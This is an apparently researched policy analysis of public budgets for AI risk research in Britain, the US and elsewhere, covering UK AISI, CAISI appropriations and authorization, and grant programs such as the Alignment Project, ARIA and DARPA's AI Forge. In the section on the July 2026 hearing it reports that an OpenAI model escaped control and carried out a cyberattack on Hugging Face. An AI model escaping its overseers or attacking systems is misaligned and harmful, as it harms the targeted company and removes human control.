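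The institute gets much of its computing from outside its own budget. It has priority access to Britain's AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, and to the country's program for building a larger one. Together they represent more than £1.5 billion of computing. In 2025-26 the money for the AI Research Resource was in UK Research and Innovation's budget. UK AISI can therefore run large experiments without buying the machines, but £60 million understates what its work costs the public.

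The more UK AISI uses the computers, the more its budget understates its cost. If the machines last five years and the institute takes 5 percent of their capacity, its share of the £1.5 billion would be £75 million, or £15 million a year, which is a quarter of its budget. At 1 percent, its share would be £3 million a year. The break-up of DSIT may have made the institute's access to the computers a little less secure, because UK Research and Innovation went to the business department while the institute went to the Cabinet Office.

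Developers also supply some computing power. A company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) private will usually run the model on its own servers while UK AISI tests it remotely. The public supercomputers are most useful for work that outsiders cannot do through remote access, such as training models or examining their internal workings.

The institute also spends some of its budget on grants, though the share is uncertain. In March 2025, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute. If the institute paid the whole amount from its original 2025-26 budget, it spent about 8 percent of that budget on the fund.

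### Cost per employee and share of public spending

Dividing the 2026-27 budget by the number of technical staff gives an upper limit on the cost of each:

£60 million ÷ 100 = £600,000

The same calculation for the revised 2025-26 budget gives £690,000. Both figures overstate the cost per employee, because the institute has more than 100 technical staff and the calculation excludes all other staff. If the institute had 200 staff in total, the 2026-27 figure would be £300,000 per employee. These figures don't measure pay, since the budget also covers the institute's other costs.

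The UK government spends roughly £1.4 trillion a year on everything from pensions to defense. The institute's share in 2026-27 is therefore:

£60 million ÷ £1,400,000 million = 0.0043 percent

UK AISI receives about 0.004 percent of all public spending, or £1 in every £23,000. An increase to £100 million a year would raise that share to about 0.007 percent. Research spending is a more informative comparison, since most public money goes to services and benefits unrelated to science. In 2025-26 the government allocated £20.4 billion to research and development across all departments, and the institute's original £66 million was 0.32 percent of that. Its £60 million for 2026-27 is 0.43 percent of DSIT's planned research budget.

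## The budget of the US center for AI testing

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Commerce Department also received $10 million for the center from a fund for computer upgrades, which it is expected to repay. For FY2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the president requested $27 million. Congress was still negotiating in November, and a temporary law was funding the center at roughly its previous level.

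### Three years at $10 million

The budget has stayed flat partly because Congress kept missing its own deadlines. For FY2025 it extended existing funding for the whole year instead of passing new spending bills, and such extensions usually carry forward the previous year's amounts. For FY2026 it reached a deal only after a record-breaking government shutdown. The House approved the bill that funds NIST by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. According to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

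In an explanatory statement for that law, the appropriations committees set out how NIST should divide its money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the amounts as "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI. Spending $54 million on AI research would have gone against these instructions, but NIST's managers could decide how much of the $10 million to give the center, and could have complied by giving it $3 million.

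The center seems to have received the full amount. It already has a base of $11 million in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which explains the president's request to Congress. NIST may have chosen to add the extra million itself, since it counts $56 million for AI in FY2026, $1 million more than the minimum.

If CAISI spent all $10 million on staff, it could employ about 50 people and would have nothing left for computers, travel or contracts. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The estimate for CAISI assumes a salary of $143,913, plus about 37 percent for benefits, which is the rate NIST budgets. That salary is the lower of the two that apply to most of the research posts NIST wants to add in FY2027; the other is $169,279.

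CAISI received $10 million of the $55 million allocated to NIST's AI research for FY2026, but some websites that advise organizations about grants attribute the full amount to the center. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), for example, described the $55 million as the largest allocation in CAISI's history. A month earlier, the same website had published the correct split of $10 million for the center and $45 million for other AI research, in *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, gave the same split in an April 2026 letter to House appropriators. They asked for more money for both NIST and CAISI without naming a sum.

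Counting the full $55 million as CAISI's budget makes US funding look much closer to Britain's than it is. UK AISI's budget is about eight times the $10 million Congress gave CAISI, but less than one and a half times $55 million. The other $45 million pays for public research, including work on how to measure the reliability and security of AI systems. Most of it belongs in category C, the widest of the three categories of public spending, and only CAISI's budget belongs in category A.

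### The modernization loan

In July 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and shared technology for federal agencies, announced $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund to expand the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The fund works more like a lender than an investor, although GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) calls the money an investment. An agency uses the money to modernize its technology, which should lower its costs, and is supposed to repay the fund after a set period, as FedScoop explained in an article on the fund's expiry. A testing center fits this model badly because better evaluations of AI models don't reduce the Commerce Department's computing bills, even though they may be worth a great deal to the public.

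The loan explains why some sources put the center's annual budget at $15 million. Spread evenly over FY2025 and FY2026, it adds $5 million a year to the regular $10 million. NIST's accounts suggest that the split was less even, since they include a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in FY2025. NIST does not link the transfer to CAISI, but its source and purpose match the fund. If it was the first installment of the loan, the center had $14.3 million that year and was still due $5.7 million.

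NIST lists no similar transfer for FY2026, so the second installment may have come late or through another Commerce Department account. In June 2026, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, proposed $10 million to repay a loan to the department. She evidently thought the department owed the full amount.

Unless the Commerce Department found the money elsewhere, repaying the $10 million loan would take all of CAISI's appropriation for one year, or a fifth of it each year for five years. The $15 million figure is therefore a fair estimate of what the center had available in those two years, but it is 50% more than Congress gave it.

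NIST doesn't always use its money in the year it gets it. In FY2025 it had $51.0 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million, about three-quarters. For FY2026 it planned to obligate $70.0 million, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation, by drawing on leftover funds. Its AI program had 81 positions in FY2025 but the equivalent of only 67 full-time employees. Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025, which probably explains much of the gap.

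These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and CAISI may have spent its full share. They are still some reason for caution about what a budget increase would achieve, because if NIST cannot hire quickly, extra money from Congress may not produce any extra research for a year or two.

### The request for FY2027

In April 2026, the White House asked Congress for a large budget increase for CAISI, but NIST officials have given different figures for it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June 16, shows the center's budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST's formal submission to Congress shows an increase of $16 million, to a total of $27 million.

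An inflation adjustment explains the difference. NIST had $56.0 million for AI in FY2026. It added $0.947 million to cover rising costs, which gave it a base of $56.947 million for the following year. Its request for all AI work in FY2027 is $73.0 million, so the size of the increase depends on the starting point:

$73.0 million − $56.0 million = $17.0 million

$73.0 million − $56.947 million = $16.053 million

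The better figure for CAISI's budget is $27 million, which is its base of $11 million plus the $16.053 million that NIST assigned to it. Gates and Szakal apparently assigned the center the whole $17.0 million, but that includes an inflation adjustment for NIST's entire AI program, most of which is outside the center.

About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The testing is clearly AI risk science. The $5 million is harder to classify because it could fund evaluations of a model's political slant as well as its ability to help with a cyberattack. NIST also justifies the whole increase as a way to speed up the adoption of American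 AI abroad, which has little to do with risk.

The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST assumes that filling the posts will take time, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts ($3.0 million), other outside services ($2.1 million) and equipment ($1.8 million).

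The highest salary on the list is $169,279, while UK AISI advertises salaries of up to about $195,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate. CAISI would thus be recruiting from the same small group of people as UK AISI while offering less money.

With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in FY2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from FY2029 instead of five. If the center spent its whole budget on these evaluations, each would cost about $3.4 million in FY2027 with the increase and $2.8 million without it. By FY2029, each would cost about $2.2 million either way. The number of evaluations is a crude measure of output because a short comparison of two chatbots counts the same as a six-month study of whether a model helps people make nerve agents.

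### The cut to the rest of NIST

The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54 percent, from $1,847.1 million to $854.0 million. Two-thirds of the cut, $663.2 million out of $993.2 million, consists of earmarks, which are one-time grants for particular projects that individual members of Congress choose. A president's request normally leaves earmarks out. Without them, the cut is 28 percent.

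The remaining $330 million comes from three places. NIST would save $175 million by ending federal support for a network of centers that advise small manufacturers. It would lose about $115 million for laboratory research and about $40 million for its buildings. The table gives the figures from Gates and Szakal's slides, in millions of dollars.

| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
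|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

Earmarks distort the previous year's figures in the opposite direction. In FY2026 NIST's research account grew by $392 million, but $405 million of the account went to earmarks, and the money for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13 million.

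AI is the only NIST program for which the president requested an increase. Adjusted for inflation, funding would fall by $29.5 million for quantum science, $20.4 million for biotechnology, and $4.5 million for cybersecurity and privacy. CAISI's share of NIST's budget, excluding earmarks, would rise from just under 1 percent to about 3 percent.

The cuts could still make CAISI's work harder. The center tests models for biological and cyber risks, and experts in NIST's biotechnology and cybersecurity programs are obvious people to consult. NIST does not plan to cut positions in those programs, so the experts should still be there, but they would have less money for equipment and outside contracts.

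### The request in Congress

For FY2026, Congress gave NIST's research account $492 million more than the president had requested, although most of the difference was earmarks. If Congress does the same for FY2027, NIST will avoid the worst of the cut, but CAISI may not get its increase.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its version first. It sent U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026) to the full House on May 15, along with House Report 119-652, which explains the committee's choices. The bill would restore the support for small manufacturers and add $274.6 million in earmarks. But it would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say this is a cut of $119 million from the previous year.

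Under that total, CAISI can receive its full increase only if NIST's other laboratories are cut slightly more than the president proposed. Gates and Szakal break the House bill down by account and give no separate sum for CAISI, so their figures do not show whether the House kept the increase.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill much later, on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year had started. The bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, was a working draft for the committee, and its heading still had "June" in it, presumably from an earlier schedule.

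The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, puts NIST's funding at $1.1 billion but gives no figure for CAISI and does not separate out earmarks. The Senate would give NIST's regular programs more than the House would if the $1.1 billion includes no earmarks, but less if it includes more than about $75 million of them. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents NIST's work on AI, along with quantum science and weather research, as a way to improve American competitiveness. This argument does not depend on any view about the risks of AI, so it could win votes for NIST's AI budget without directing any of the money to CAISI.

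A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, 2026. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported in November that Congress was still negotiating the funding levels. Under a stopgap, an agency can usually spend only at the previous year's rate and cannot start new programs, so CAISI probably still has the equivalent of $10 million or $11 million a year.

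By December 11, a fifth of the fiscal year (72 days) will have passed. If Congress then approved the full increase, CAISI would have less than ten months to recruit for 34 posts and award the related contracts. If Congress instead extended the stopgap for the rest of the year, as it did for FY2025, the center would get no increase unless lawmakers wrote an exception for it.

### The authorization bill

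While appropriators work on the annual budget, the House science committee wants to make CAISI permanent in law. On June 25, 2026, it voted 29 to 0 for Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would authorize $20 million for the center in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, which would restore the initials CAISI.

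The authorized sum is double the center's recent appropriation, but $7 million less than the president requested for FY2027. Obernolte himself called it "insufficient" for the work that the bill requires, Roll Call reported. According to House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that the committee took up, the center would have to:

- evaluate AI systems from American developers and from foreign adversaries, including classified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
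- study and improve defenses against the theft, tampering and misuse of AI models
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them
- compare the progress of AI in the United States with that of its adversaries.

According to its record of the meeting, the House Science Committee then expanded the list to include standards for AI agents, research on interpretability, and assessments of how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. It did not raise the authorized sum to pay for the additions.

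*Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Obernolte, 2026) would have replaced the bill's $20 million for the center with $100 million a year. Obernolte withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed, and he expected a better estimate by the time the bill reached the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a larger sum but did not want it to "undermine future progress on the bill". He didn't explain how it might, but perhaps he thought that some members who would vote for a small testing center would balk at spending five times as much on it.

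Lofgren said she would have voted for the $100 million. Her own proposal was smaller, and she withdrew it too. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have authorized $38 million for FY2027 alone, including $10 million to repay the loan. That would have left $28 million for the center's work, the same figure as in the slides Gates and Szakal had presented the week before.

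The question came up again before the same committee on July 22, when Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whether CAISI had enough money. Kratsios answered that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly because it has to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in government.

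OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had escaped control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the center's work was urgent, and said the center needed "closer to $100 million a year".

Kratsios's statement is useful evidence of the administration's position because he is the president's chief science official and the statement was consistent with the request for $27 million. He did not endorse $100 million. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he told lawmakers at the same hearing that overall federal science funding would fall in 2027, so the administration wants a larger CAISI within a smaller science budget.

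The proposals for CAISI's budget are at very different stages:

| Sum | Period | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | FY2024 and FY2025 | Appropriated |
| Up to $10 million | FY2026 | Appropriated |
| $10 million | FY2025 and FY2026 | Loan |
| $27 million | FY2027 | President's request |
| $20 million a year | FY2027 to FY2032 | Authorization, approved in committee |
| $38 million, including $10 million for the loan | FY2027 | Authorization, withdrawn |
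| $100 million a year | FY2027 to FY2032 | Authorization, withdrawn |

### Why authorization alone pays for nothing

Obernolte's amendment would not have given CAISI any more money even if it had passed, because the US Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money without an appropriation. If H.R. 9363 became law and the appropriations committees kept CAISI's budget at $10 million, the center would have to carry out more duties with the same money.

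Congress has funded CAISI for three years without passing an authorization like H.R. 9363. The agency would therefore lose little in the short term if the bill stalled, but it would lose most or all of the $16 million increase if Congress failed to agree on the FY2027 appropriation.

An authorized sum can still influence appropriators. Supporters can point to it when they ask for money, and opponents can treat it as an upper limit. House rules let members object to an appropriation larger than the authorized amount, although the House often waives them. A $20 million authorization could therefore weaken the case for the president's $27 million, which is a practical reason to change the number before the bill passes.

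A commerce secretary can currently rename or reorganize the center, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025, or close it. The bill would make this harder even if it brought the center no money, but its provisions would expire five years after it takes effect. If it became law in early 2027, they would expire in early 2032, before the end of the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money.

The center could also pay as many as 15 technical experts outside the normal federal scale, up to the vice president's salary. That would address Kratsios's concern about recruitment better than extra posts at $169,279. Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15 but again withdrew his amendment because he did not know the right number.

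The bill would also require the commerce secretary to report CAISI's budget, goals and any staffing gaps each year to the House and Senate committees that oversee it. An official annual figure would make errors such as the $55 million easier to correct.

The confidentiality clause may be the most important one for evidence-first policy. The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had given it for testing, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. The center itself would have no power to make or enforce rules.

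There is a good argument for the clause. The tests are voluntary, and without the clause a company would have little reason to reveal a model's flaws to an agency that might pass them on to a regulator, so the center might receive much less information. But the clause would also prevent regulators from acting on some of the government's best evidence, even when it showed a serious danger. The center's own test results may fall outside the clause, depending on how courts and officials read it, and Congress could still pass a new law in response to them. The bill would let the director decide whether to publish the results.

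Congress could also authorize the center through bills other than H.R. 9363. In February 2026, Todd Young, Maria Cantwell and other senators introduced S. 3952, which has its own section on the center. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft bill that would authorize CAISI, add safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Combining these measures might win over members who care more about state laws than about testing. It would also tie the center's future to whether federal law should override state AI laws, one of the most contested questions in American AI policy.

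## Research grants and the spending of other governments

Since 2024, British public bodies have announced about £95 million for AI risk research by outside teams, including some money from companies and charities. The largest program has since shifted toward cybersecurity. The United States has no comparable total. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research outside medicine, ran a $20 million safety program that last accepted applications in January 2024. The closest program to a successor did not begin until 2026. The European Union, which legislated on AI without waiting for more evidence, has announced much less for its AI Office than Britain gives UK AISI.

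### UK AISI's smaller grants

UK AISI's first grants were for "systemic" safety, meaning AI's effects on things a whole society depends on, such as hospitals, banks and power grids. The government opened the scheme on October 15, 2024. Its announcement, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, lists deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks among the threats the scheme was meant to address. The first phase had £4 million of the £8.5 million earmarked for the whole scheme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

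The UK AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications and funded 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each. If every project got the maximum, the grants totalled £4 million. The other £4.5 million was for later phases, which may never have opened. The institute's *Grants* page lists only the first 20 projects and shows the application window as closed.

The £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. UK AISI offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could support between 25 and 100 projects. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply to study problems such as criminal misuse, attacks on a model's safeguards, and human oversight of systems that act on their own. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the fund gave priority to work that would not happen without the grant.

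These are small sums for this kind of research. UK AISI advertised salaries of up to £145,000 for its own researchers that year. At that top salary, the largest grant would pay one person for less than 17 months, with nothing left for computing or overheads. The institute also pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but a three-person nonprofit might struggle to make payroll. UK AISI allows one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

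Neither scheme had announced contributions from companies or charities. The next one depended on them.

### The Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including when the systems become too capable for people to check all their work. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

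OpenAI's gift is about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million that arrived after the launch. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed, as did charities and investors including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The public funders besides UK AISI include two other British research bodies and the Australian and Canadian AI safety institutes. Canada's institute offered up to $1 million for Canadian researchers through CIFAR, a research organization in Toronto. CIFAR also listed up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

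UK AISI has not published how much each funder gave, so the public share is uncertain. It is at most £21.4 million, the amount left after OpenAI's contribution, and probably much less. The "more than £15 million" in grants that UK AISI advertises is probably the Alignment Project's original total, which included money from Anthropic and Amazon, so counting all of it as public money would probably overstate British spending.

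AI companies that pay for research into whether their products can be controlled could influence who gets the money. UK AISI reduces this risk by choosing the recipients itself, with outside reviewers. A more practical concern is that the size of the program depends on the donors' goodwill. Without OpenAI's contribution, the fund would have been a fifth smaller, and no law obliges the company to give again. Still, ministers raised several million pounds from the industry for public research without imposing a levy.

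Demand was far greater than the money available. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 teams to submit full proposals and funded 60, or about one applicant in 13. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted teams at the same average would have cost about £18 million. Some of their proposals were presumably weak, so this is an upper estimate of how much more the institute could have usefully spent on the shortlist.

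The three projects that UK AISI chose as examples give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI. One of their questions is what a system should remember or forget, since developers can design an AI's memory in a way that nobody can design a person's.
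- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of system a training run will produce.

Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few senior people, though separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

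All three projects are long-term work that may eventually make AI safer, but a minister deciding next year whether to require pre-release testing would learn more from evaluations of existing models. Alignment research is therefore a poor answer to the complaint that the evidence for regulation is thin.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. By August, the institute stated on the project's website that applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but its budget had just fallen by £9 million and the government was breaking up its parent department, either of which could explain the change. Healey's extra £120 million, announced in October, might pay for another round.

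### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest British program, Safeguarded AI, which launched in 2024 and has £59 million in funding. The Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund and the first phase of the systemic grants have £36 million combined.

ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the proposed actions of a more powerful AI against a mathematical model of the world and allow only those it could prove safe. Under this plan, mathematicians and programmers would develop the theory and tools, a single nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would try out the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

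ARIA canceled the £18 million award in November 2025, after paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals. David Dalrymple, who then directed the program, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon develop most of the needed capabilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

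In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of trials in energy, medicine and other physical systems. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says that the speed of progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper made most sense if developers restricted access to their most dangerous systems. ARIA decided that this condition no longer held and that defenses against cyberattacks were more urgent.

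The program now aims to help fleets of AI agents write software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the current funding call, under which teams work in eight-week sprints and a separate team attacks what they build. The program's total funding is still £59 million.

ARIA was probably right to cancel the award, since £18 million was too much to pay for capabilities that OpenAI or Anthropic would have within a year or two. The episode also shows how badly multi-year grants fit a field in which models change every few months. But the program now produces less of the evidence that evidence-first policy needs. Proven-secure software reduces the harm that AI-assisted hackers can do, so work on it still counts as AI risk science, but it won't help legislators judge how dangerous a given model is.

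These figures improve the earlier estimate of category B, which covers the institutes' budgets plus grants for outside risk research. If ARIA's money lasts four years, it adds £14.75 million a year to UK AISI's £60 million, for a total of about £75 million. The public part of the Alignment Project, if spread over two years, adds at most £10.7 million a year, which would bring the total to about £85 million. The £75 million figure is better if UK AISI paid its contribution out of its own budget.

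### The National Science Foundation

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was the main American grant program with AI safety as its stated purpose. The agency planned to spend $10 million in each of FY2023 and FY2024 on about 18 projects (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave NSF $5 million for the program. If that was part of the $20 million, taxpayers paid $15 million, or $7.5 million a year. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner, Good Ventures, from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

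The program took a broad view of safety. It covered research on systems that fail without warning, systems that are confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. It excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers.

NSF funded a narrower set of projects, awarding $10.9 million to 11 of them in the first round. Two, one at Harvard and one run jointly by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were explicitly about systems that generate text or other content. Most of the others dealt with robots, self-driving cars, power grids or the general theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. NSF had written the call for proposals before most researchers turned to chatbots. Some of the mathematics may carry over to today's models, but very little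 of this work bears on whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

NSF has archived the program. The agency spends more than $700 million a year on AI of all kinds, according to its *Super Intelligence* page, so the safety program at its peak was about 1.4 percent of NSF's AI spending.

The president has twice asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half. For FY2026 he requested $3.9 billion and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. For FY2027 he requested $3.96 billion. The House bill would provide $7.0 billion, a 20 percent cut, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). COSSA represents social scientists and opposes the cuts.

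If NSF spread the president's proposed cut evenly, its AI spending would fall from $700 million to about $317 million. It probably wouldn't do so, because the White House and the House committee both want AI to have priority. Social science is in more danger, because the president's request would abolish NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. That directorate is the natural funder of studies of how people and institutions use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most neglected. The House bill neither accepts nor rejects the abolition, although the committee encouraged NSF to support research on what AI means for society.

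NSF also runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing power, data and AI models that their universities can't afford. Nearly three years after NAIRR began, NSF still calls it a pilot. It serves all kinds of AI research, so, like Britain's public supercomputers, it belongs in category B only to the extent that risk researchers use it. It matters to them because studying the internal workings of a large model requires running it many times, and a $1 million grant that also pays several students' stipends doesn't leave much money for computing.

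### AI Forge and other defense programs

In June 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and NSF announced AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA (2026) traces it to a line in the AI Action Plan that called for such a program with CAISI's help. The plan gave CAISI no money for this research, but some was evidently available in the defense budget.

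DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) makes an argument similar to the economic case for public funding. Companies give little attention to many of the AI problems that matter most for national security because solving them would not soon produce something to sell. Officials and eight leading AI companies met in January 2026 to identify these problems, and DARPA published 15 research challenges. It intends to revise the list every six months, which suits the pace of AI better than a program with aims fixed for four years.

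In the first cycle, each project could cost up to $1.5 million, plus computing costs, and last 12 months, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. An earlier notice, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), suggested a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more. Only American universities and military academies can apply, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Recipients are expected to release their results under open-source licenses, so companies and foreign governments could use them too.

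DARPA has not announced a total. If it funded one project at the maximum for each of the 15 challenges, the first cycle would cost $22.5 million, more than twice CAISI's annual appropriation. But in August the program's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

The challenges for the second cycle are closer to the concerns of people who fear losing control of AI. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists controlling AI systems that do research by themselves and verifying scientific results from systems more expert than any human. But the program is for military and intelligence users, who want AI they can rely on in the field, so a finding that a commercial chatbot is dangerous to the public would be a by-product.

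DARPA also pays contractors for related work. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract to find weaknesses in battlefield AI, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it has $3.7 million to develop ways of measuring when an AI system can be trusted. DARPA's CLARA program combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can verify a system's conclusions, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. The BAE contract is defense testing and belongs in category C. Kitware's is closer to B, because a general method for measuring reliability could be useful to any tester.

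| Program | Main funder | Total | Size of awards | Company or charity money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety grants, from 2024 | UK AISI | £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | None announced |
| Challenge Fund, from 2025 | UK AISI | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | None announced |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | UK AISI and partners | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | £5.6 million from OpenAI, plus unpublished amounts |
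| Safeguarded AI, from 2024 | ARIA | £59 million | Varies | None announced |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, FY2023 and FY2024 | NSF | $20 million planned | Up to $1.5 million | $5 million from Open Philanthropy |
| AI Forge, from 2026 | DARPA and NSF | Not announced | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle | Not announced |

### Why American spending is hard to add up

The US government requested a total of $2.8 billion for AI research in FY2026 across the agencies that report to a White House committee, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Nobody can work out how much of this total is for risk research, because agencies classify their projects by technology rather than purpose.

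The artificial intelligence category, one of the committee's 12, covers AI security and evaluation design, but also better perception, planning and reasoning. One of its priorities is to make AI "more efficient and robust", which combines a commercial goal with a safety goal. Cybersecurity has a separate category, and so do robots and autonomous systems, where an agency might record a project on safe self-driving cars. If risk research makes up 1 percent of the $2.8 billion, the government requested $28 million for it, and at 5 percent it requested $140 million.

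The figures are also late. The committee published its supplement in May 2026, a year after the president's request and four months after Congress had passed the budget. Its latest figures for actual spending are for FY2024.

Counting individual grants raises different problems. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a Georgetown University study, covers 235,692 federal grants awarded between 2017 and May 2023. The analysts found that agencies differ a lot in how they report grants, and they used a commercial tool to sort the grants into fields. The tool put 19,459 of them under "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", a field that ranges from medical scans to language models. The study also leaves out contracts, which DARPA uses to pay BAE and Kitware.

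Some awards would be hard to categorize even with a perfect database. A method for detecting unusual inputs, for example, might stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice or help a factory robot waste fewer parts. Agencies could settle most of these cases at almost no cost by recording the main purpose of each award when they make it, though classified work would still be missing from the database.

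Figures for public spending to promote AI are much easier to find. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion in July 2026 to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science.

### Other governments

Several other governments have set up AI safety institutes or given the job to an existing body. The table shows the funding they announced at the time, in their own currencies. Later budgets may differ.

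| Government | Body | Sum announced | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | €46.5 million initial budget | Announced in 2024, no period given |
| European Union | Contracts for technical help to the AI Office | About €9 million | Tender of 2025 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Announced in 2022 |
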